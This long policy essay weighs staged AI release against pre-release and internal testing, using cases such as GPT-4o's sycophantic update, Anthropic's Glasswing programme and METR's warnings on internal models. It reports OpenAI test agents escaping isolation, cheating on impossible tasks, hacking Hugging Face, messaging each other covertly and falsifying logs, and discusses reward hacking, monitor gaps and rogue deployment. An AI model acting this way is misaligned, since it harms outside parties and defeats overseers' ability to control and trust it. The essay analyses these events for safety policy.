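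## The case for releasing in stages and learning from use

The imaginary developer spends 35 weeks planning, training and testing before any customer uses its model. Supporters of staged release think it can only start learning most of what it needs to know about the model's safety in week 36, when customers begin using it. They would keep testing before release short, let a small group use the model sooner, fix what goes wrong, and then give more people access.

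OpenAI calls releasing models in stages and learning from their use "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this approach on OpenAI's expectation that AI will progress through a series of steadily more useful systems. OpenAI thinks people learn to make the next system safe by using the current one. It used to expect AI to leap in one moment from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, people could only practise for the leap by treating each earlier system with more caution than it seemed to need.

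The practice goes back to GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write passable paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI now presents its initial refusal to publish the full model as a product of the old view. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, disagrees and considers the caution fully consistent with iterative deployment. He seems right, since OpenAI released the model in steps and watched what happened. But GPT-2 couldn't do much damage, so its harmless release is weak evidence about today's models.

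### What use can teach

The argument begins with the claim that harm depends on the setting as much as on the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Testing the model alone would show only that it writes well. Whether the theft succeeds depends on spam filters, browser warnings and the victim's bank, so they would put most of the defences there.

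People also use models in ways their developers don't expect. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it worried mainly about disinformation campaigns. Two years later, it reported that misuse had often taken other forms, including advertisements for dubious medical products. In 2026, limited internal use of an OpenAI model that works unaided for very long periods exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that developers can learn from use, although the users were employees and the model was still unreleased.

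Some faults are also too rare for any test of ordinary size. Suppose that a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000:

| People with access | Chance that it harms at least one | Average number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 500 million | Practically certain | 5,000 |

Suppose a fault affects one in 100,000 users of a model that will eventually have 500 million users. A tester with 1,000 volunteers would almost certainly miss it. If the developer pauses the release at a million users, notices the ten cases and repairs the fault, it spares nearly 5,000 other people. This is the best argument for releasing in stages, because neither more testing nor an immediate general release works as well.

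The table also shows that a small release limits the damage but also limits what the developer can learn. At 10,000 users, the developer will probably see no harm and may conclude that the model is safe. Even at a million users, somebody has to notice the ten people harmed and connect what happened to them with the model.

A gradual release also gives everyone else time to adapt. Schools can change their exams, and banks can change how they check a caller's identity. Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy they call resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later reply to misreadings of the essay, they want policymakers to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Narayanan's slides on the same work, *AI as Normal Technology*, summarize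 the advice as improving resilience and promoting diffusion, meaning wider use of AI.

Critics can object that the essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome and puts no probabilities on the others, which are mostly what precaution is for. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though their median outcome is a year without a fire. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a good argument against a ban or a state monopoly on frontier models, but four weeks of testing is hardly drastic. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and a duty to test and report would help with that.

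### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. One change was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The candidate versions that scored best on intelligence and safety went into an A/B test, in which small groups of real users get different versions of a product. Users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

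The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Managers went with the good test results despite the unease of a few experts.

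The update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone by Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. More seriously, the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's written instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

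Supporters of staged release can point out that automated tests, an A/B test and an expert review all failed to stop a fault that the public noticed almost immediately. OpenAI was also able to undo the release within days. The company concluded that tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtler problems.

Critics think OpenAI should have caught this one. Its staff had noticed the problem, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had led its tests for dangerous capabilities, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own rules for its models. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he blamed the failure on OpenAI not running the right tests.

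The critics have the stronger argument here. The A/B test was a small release to real users and should have revealed the problem, but its results were misleading because people like flattery. Users' ratings had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI then went from a small group to hundreds of millions of people in two days, which is barely a staged release. Most of the remedies it announced apply before launch: tests for sycophancy, more weight for expert testers, and a rule that bad behaviour can block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers in some cases, which would add a stage.

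The withdrawal also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI restored a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering, and a less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Such cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis or which version was responsible, but OpenAI was in a poor position to find out, because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet for signs of distress. Use exposed the ridiculous flattery in a weekend, but it took months to expose the more serious problem.

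### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview far more cautiously. On 7 April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the first weeks, explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model, and that many companies would soon have similar models.

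Outside tests support the view that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, the skill defenders need most.

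By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Epoch AI counted 262% more serious flaws on the public register across 21 notable organisations in May than in the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and some of the increase may reflect more money spent on looking.

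Results for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much weaker. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of these and found 1,587 to be real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it wouldn't document.

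By November, the dispute had moved on to how to count the fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, and noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against Anthropic's public dashboard and found 629 fixes. VulnCheck's count was lower because it included only fixes with one particular status in the register. Cornelißen adds that neither figure includes companies' quiet fixes to their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

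The higher figure is fairer, but it is still only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Many reports also wasted people's time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports he had analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and 6 described minor ones, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

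Attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly registered flaws credited to Anthropic, which VulnCheck also regards as a sign of hype. That number is hard to interpret because it would also be low if the project had achieved its purpose, which was for defenders to repair flaws before attackers found them.

The head start lasted nine weeks. It ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its more heavily protected counterpart, Fable 5, which the government soon forced it to withdraw for a few weeks. Software makers conventionally get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. Nine weeks was long enough for Mozilla, which has paid engineers and controls its own code, but too short for many volunteers. Future head starts may be shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90 days to 30 for serious flaws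 and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the deadlines were shortened because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

One result favours wider release. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks of Anthropic launching a tool for such repairs. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were, so the number can't be compared with the 75 serious flaws repaired in open-source projects. Still, it suggests that defenders benefit substantially when many of them have a decent model, even if only a few have the best one.

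Glasswing is a success for staged release, though a modest one outside the big companies. But Anthropic knew to restrict Mythos Preview because it had tested the model first. A developer that relied on use to reveal the danger would have released the model to everyone and learned about its hacking ability when victims reported attacks.

### What waiting costs

Each week of testing before release delays the model's benefits by a week. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued this about AI in 2019 and favored the innovation principle over the precautionary principle. The best measurements of the benefits lost to such delays come from medicine.

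In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness and FDA approval for new drugs. Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman attributed the fall to the law and estimated that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. He also found that the law saved patients little money on useless drugs, because doctors were already learning from use which drugs didn't work and abandoning them.

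Later economists blamed the law less. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978 and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, though the American decline was steeper. Regulation therefore explained only part of the decline.

Other studies looked at what happened after 1992, when drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from the quicker access, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But that same year, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before the new deadlines later had more safety problems. FDA staff disputed some of their data.

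Waiting sometimes prevents great harm. Thalidomide was already on sale in Europe when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the American applicant for more evidence. Doctors in Europe then learned from the drug's use that it caused birth defects, after many children had been harmed. The FDA did not approve the drug at that time.

On balance, this evidence shows that slow approval can lead to a great many deaths, and that faster review was probably worth its risks. It is less relevant to testing AI models, because approving a drug takes months on top of years of trials, while outside testing of a frontier model takes weeks. A customer who waits five more weeks for a model can also keep using the previous one, but a patient may have no other treatment. Peltzman's findings are a much stronger argument against an FDA for AI than against 20 business days of testing.

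### When the lesson comes too late

Learning from mistakes works only if people can recover from them. In the earlier table, a developer with a million users learns about the fault after it harms ten people. If the rare event is instead a user making a pathogen with the model's help, one case could be a catastrophe, and repairing the model afterwards would not undo the harm.

OpenAI expects that some models' risks may become unacceptable even relative to their benefits. It might then test such models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI has developed, not the AI itself. It has begun to take such precautions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. The company paused internal work that didn't meet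 stricter security rules and planned tests with government agencies, while still aiming for a broad release.

This reply is sensible, but accepting it means giving up a large part of the argument. Developers would learn from use only when the harm is recoverable and would otherwise rely on tests. They would also need tests to know whether a model's harm is recoverable.

Narayanan and Kapoor can also reply that society should be able to survive a bad release. If a government makes laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, for example, the screening works against everyone, including people who use a stolen or untested model, which testing before release can't do. But someone has to build these defences first, and Narayanan says of our preparedness for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". Anyone less confident of that has reason to want tests in the meantime.

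Published weights are a harder case, since OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o if it had published the weights. A developer can publish weights in stages, starting with smaller and weaker models, as with GPT-2, but each step is permanent. OpenAI therefore thinks a developer should consider before release how a malicious person might retrain the model, which requires testing first. Supporters of open weights can answer that a rival will publish something similar within months anyway. Sometimes that is true, and then a delay helps only as far as defenders use the extra time. Glasswing suggests that a company with its own engineers can do a lot in that time, while a volunteer can do rather little.

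Harms that users don't see are a problem even when a release is reversible. The person who receives a fraudulent email doesn't know which model wrote it. Someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged is unlikely to complain, and may give the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up. Supporters reply that developers can search for such harms once they know about them. OpenAI now searches for signs of self-harm, and estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people, though many may have been ill already.

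OpenAI explained its earlier neglect by saying that far fewer people had sought deeply personal advice from ChatGPT a year before. But its staff had been debating emotional dependence on chatbots since 2020, when many users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, tested how the technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found some of the answers disturbing. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

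The case for staged release also depends heavily on whether AI improves steadily. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, a year of experience with one is good preparation for the next. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI notes that earlier models could rarely write exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, while Mythos Preview often could. Experience with those models was therefore limited preparation for Mythos Preview.

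## The case that testing at release comes too late

Supporters of testing before release and supporters of staged release disagree about what a developer should know when outsiders first get its model. METR thinks developers need to start asking earlier, because a company can endanger the public before release by keeping a powerful model on its servers or using it internally. Its January 2025 essay on danger before deployment pointed out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others concentrated on tests before release, as did METR's own earlier work. That focus makes sense if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass use.

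### How a model can do harm before its release

METR worries about theft, insiders and the model's own actions. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filters around it, and someone who steals the company's methods can build another model. An employee might misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, might pursue a goal that nobody gave it. It could sabotage the company's research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, perhaps while it is still in training.

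The imaginary developer with the 36-week calendar finished pretraining in week 18, so it had weights worth stealing about two months before its main tests began in week 26. If someone had stolen them in week 20, the test results would have been just as reassuring.

METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require strong security long before deployment. It also objects to the secrecy. If a company doesn't tell people it has a model that can fake photographs perfectly, they can't prepare by becoming more suspicious of photographs, and they haven't agreed to the risk.

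METR considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient. It wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do, avoid building one that their protections can't handle, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wants them to secure their existing weights before training anything more powerful, monitor staff and agents, publish how they decide to build larger models and what dangerous abilities they have found, and protect whistleblowers better. METR accepts that some secrecy helps security. A company could delay an announcement, much as someone who finds a software flaw gives the maker time to fix it before disclosing it.

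METR has since gone further on disclosure, featuring a proposal on its home page for telling the public more about the risk of people losing control of AI. In July 2026, it also urged companies to log every case where agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and to open the most serious cases to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

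The 2025 essay was mostly about what might happen. A year later, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge. The investigators also documented incidents of agents cheating, overreaching or deceiving their operators, 44 of them by the count of the advocacy newsletter secureainow in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. "Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications, and a reader in the spring of 2026 could reasonably have waited for a clearer case.

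### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearer case came in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, and had cut the models off from the internet. Agents got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. The dates below come from that account, except 27 June, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

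| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents, which it should have had no way to contact |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, but staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and the security team makes repairs |
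| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents find new ways to reach each other and the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates odd activity on its own network and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's staff had already stopped the intruders by the time OpenAI contacted them. Hugging Face announced the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role.

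The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other services, and later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The harm was limited for such a deep intrusion, perhaps partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test.

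The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks kept going and looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but acted on the assumption that the scoring program would also check how they had got them, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier for the same score.

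In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to describing such incidents as agents going "rogue" because the word makes software sound human and obscures the real issues. The word is misleading here, since the program's training to get high scores is enough to explain why it went to absurd lengths for one. That explanation isn't very reassuring, though, because companies train all their agents to complete tasks.

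OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Some agents that found the messages declined to help, and one objected that the attack was "clearly unethical".

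The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact their report, though they say they noted any important redactions. They had so many long transcripts to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They looked almost entirely at the week of the attack, so the account of what went wrong during training in May and June, which matters most to METR's argument, comes from OpenAI alone.

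### Which safeguards were missing

OpenAI had good protections but hadn't switched them on for this test. Customers get the model with written instructions, filters and a second system that reviews risky actions. When OpenAI later repeated the test conditions with ChatGPT's normal setup, the tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they covered only many training runs and most internal coding work, not this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

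This is a problem for anyone who relies on a test at release. If testers had examined the research model with its customer protections in place, they might well have found it acceptable, but the dangerous version was the one inside the company. OpenAI also never planned to release the model, so a test at release would never have taken place.

Apollo Research also concludes, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of evaluation inside AI companies. The dates still support it, since people or tools at OpenAI noticed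 trouble in late May and again on 27 June, and both times the problem lay in the response that followed.

Earlier tests would have had a better chance of catching the cheating. OpenAI later searched its records and found that cheating of this kind and forbidden messages between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. A rigorous programme would have tested checkpoints for cheating and could have seen the increase. But OpenAI found the increase with monitors it had improved using hindsight, so it's unclear how much anyone would have noticed in June.

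### What changed, and the pause on Astra

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. The pause included some training for Astra, its next major model, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and that the company restarted a large training run on 28 August. The two-week pause was separate from the halt OpenAI had announced on 7 August, which applied to Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules.

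So this was a partial pause, and OpenAI chose its length. It is still the best example so far of what METR asked for, because OpenAI slowed work on a model well before anyone outside the company could use it. It also shows that a pause needn't be ruinous. At the illustrative price used earlier, leaving 100,000 chips completely idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million, and OpenAI's chips were not all idle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some training to improve safety after the year's incidents.

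OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra and similar models, the requirement covers every use of tools. OpenAI has also changed the default when staff are unsure about an alarm. The test on 27 June carried on, but in the most severe cases staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

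The company then built a new test from the hardest tasks in the old one, with tempting targets placed around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI had concentrated on this sort of failure when it trained Astra, so the result is better evidence about whether Astra would repeat the July failure than about failures nobody has seen yet.

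### When other failures happened

Failures can reach outsiders before a model is released. Four of the 16 entries in OpenAI's published list of the main events are from before the July test began. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki in May and used it to collaborate on tasks, with some posing as its administrator. The public heard about it only around the beginning of September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months. In another case, agents created fake human identities while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing their hacking ability. These are only the cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, so they can't show what share of all failures happen before release.

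Human error also causes safeguard failures outside the public product. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors for the next eleven months. A safeguard test of the public product would have found the filters working.

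### How far internal models are ahead

METR's argument matters more when companies keep models that are much stronger than the ones they sell. Anthropic confirmed in August that it had one. Its Risk Report, which covers the period to 15 July, describes an unreleased "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then the company's best public model, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also describes it as more capable than Mythos 5, which had come out only in June.

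Within about five weeks of releasing its strongest model, then, Anthropic had a stronger one in-house. OpenAI was in the same position in July, when it described its research model as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of these gaps is harder to judge, because Model 2 has no public score to compare with a released model's, and a lead of a few weeks could mean a small or a large difference in ability.

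If a law applied only at release, Anthropic could use Model 2 for years without having to show anyone test results. The public knows about the model because Anthropic chose to publish a 186-page report. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of these reports at first, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company shared a lot of new information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

Outside checking of that information is limited. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

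### Replies to METR's argument

One reply is that internal use is safer because it reaches fewer people. A company has thousands of employees at most, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The company also knows who its employees are and can record everything they do with a model. This reply is largely right about misuse by people. If the filters are on, an employee who asks for help with a weapon is much easier to catch than a stranger using a false name.

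This argument is less convincing for agents. No employee wanted to attack Hugging Face, but about 700 agents did so while working for a company with some of the best monitoring in the world. They also left less reliable records than people would. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of their own logs. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which METR staff spent three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring, at Anthropic in the spring and at OpenAI in the autumn. They found new weaknesses both times. A developer can monitor internal use more closely than public use, but this only helps if it does so, and at present it mostly decides for itself how closely to look.

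Developers can also object that checks on training would burden ordinary research. Researchers start many small runs that produce nothing useful, and needing approval for each would slow them badly. OpenAI admits that its new controls have come at significant cost and delayed its research. The objection is strong against licensing every training run, but weaker against the rule OpenAI adopted, which relies on automatic monitoring and applies only above a set level of capability, so it wouldn't affect a university team training a small model.

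Outside evaluators could also work inside the company all year instead of approving each run. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier companies committed to this in September 2026, promising outsiders access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends that these evaluators examine at least the monitoring of agents, the limits on what agents can access, and the models' alignment. It also recommends that they publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to raise an alarm.

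Such evaluators might have asked in June why the agents were sending each other messages, though they might not have been able to stop the test. Apollo Research warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or companies ignore their findings. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, has the more basic worry that companies don't yet make clear, standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, so it's hard to know what an auditor would verify.

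Of the replies to this argument, METR most readily accepts that misuse by the public still begins at release. A novice who wants to make a pathogen can't use a model that only Anthropic's staff can reach. Shortly before release is the right time to test for that danger, and a test in the middle of training would be worse because the model and its filters wouldn't be finished. A developer that followed METR's advice would therefore do more testing in total. It would check from the first training runs for agents that exceed their permissions, secure the weights as soon as they were worth stealing, and test the safeguards against public misuse at the end.

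### Whether any test could justify building superintelligence

Some people go further than METR and think that no test available today, at any stage, could justify building superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than every human at nearly all mental tasks.

Proponents argue that testing gets harder as models become more capable than their testers, because a tester has to know the right answer or at least recognise a wrong one. A mild version of this has already happened at Anthropic, which used older models to check its training exercises for loopholes. Those models weren't capable enough to find the ones that Mythos 5.1 later exploited. Good behaviour in alignment tests isn't conclusive either. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the tests, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems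 might try to undermine human control. If testers misjudged a superintelligent system, people might have no chance to correct the mistake.

If testing a superintelligent system would avert almost none of the harm, testing it for longer doesn't help, and the decision is whether to build it at all. People who think superintelligence has even a few percent chance of ending in catastrophe then have a strong reason not to build it, at least for now.

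The most doubtful step is the assumption that tests of weaker systems reveal almost nothing about stronger ones. Developers will build a series of models before they reach superintelligence, if they reach it at all, and could learn from each. OpenAI did learn from the July incident, and Astra behaved better in the resulting test. A supporter of prohibition can answer that OpenAI learned by having an accident, and that this method is unacceptable when the damage might be permanent. Nobody can test whether the lessons will carry over to a system far beyond human ability, because no such system exists.

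In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

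This is close to the "not until it is shown to be safe" version of the precautionary principle, with public consent as an extra condition. That version is strongest when the harm could be irreversible and people can do without the product in the meantime. Both are arguably true here, since a ban on superintelligence would leave existing models in use. Critics can reply that people would give up a great deal, such as cures that only a superintelligent system might find. Consensus would also be hard to establish, because the statement doesn't specify who would judge it and a prohibition might prevent some of the experiments that could produce it. Supporters would answer that researchers can study control with weaker systems, which again raises the question of whether the results apply to more capable ones.

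A law needs more precise terms than a statement does. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill covers much more than its name suggests.

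The sponsors include precursors because a developer may not know that a training run will produce superintelligence until it has done so. A ban that applied only then would come too late in the way METR describes. But the earlier the line is drawn, the greater the number of ordinary, useful systems it forbids. The ban also has to work abroad, because if only the United States stopped, developers elsewhere could carry on and the country would lose its lead. An international agreement would avoid that, but inspectors would need to see what is running in large data centres, which could expose trade secrets and give governments a great deal of power over computing. People who support such an agreement usually accept these drawbacks because they think an unrestrained race would be worse.

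The idea of banning some kinds of AI has spread beyond campaigners. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for an evidence-based debate on whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft sells AI, so it has more to lose from a broad ban than most of the people who want one, though it could also benefit from rules that fall mainly on frontier developers.

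In November, Casar proposed a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The ban fits METR's concern well because self-improvement would happen inside companies, long before any release. But self-improvement would be hard to define. METR estimates that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic considerably, so a law would have to state how much help from AI is too much.

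## Whether tests can find the dangers that matter

Testing earlier or for longer helps only if the tests can find what is wrong with a model. Supporters of requiring evidence before release think tests find enough to base a decision on. Supporters of staged release think real use reveals far more, and people who want to prohibit superintelligence expect tests to miss the one fault nobody could repair afterwards.

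### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails with a small probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. The limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If testers see one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

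Ten thousand clean trials therefore leave room for a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. This seems tiny until a billion people use the model once a day:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Up to 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | Up to 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | Up to 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | Up to 100 |

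The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But to show that it is below one in ten million, a developer must run 30 million trials, check every one, and find no failures.

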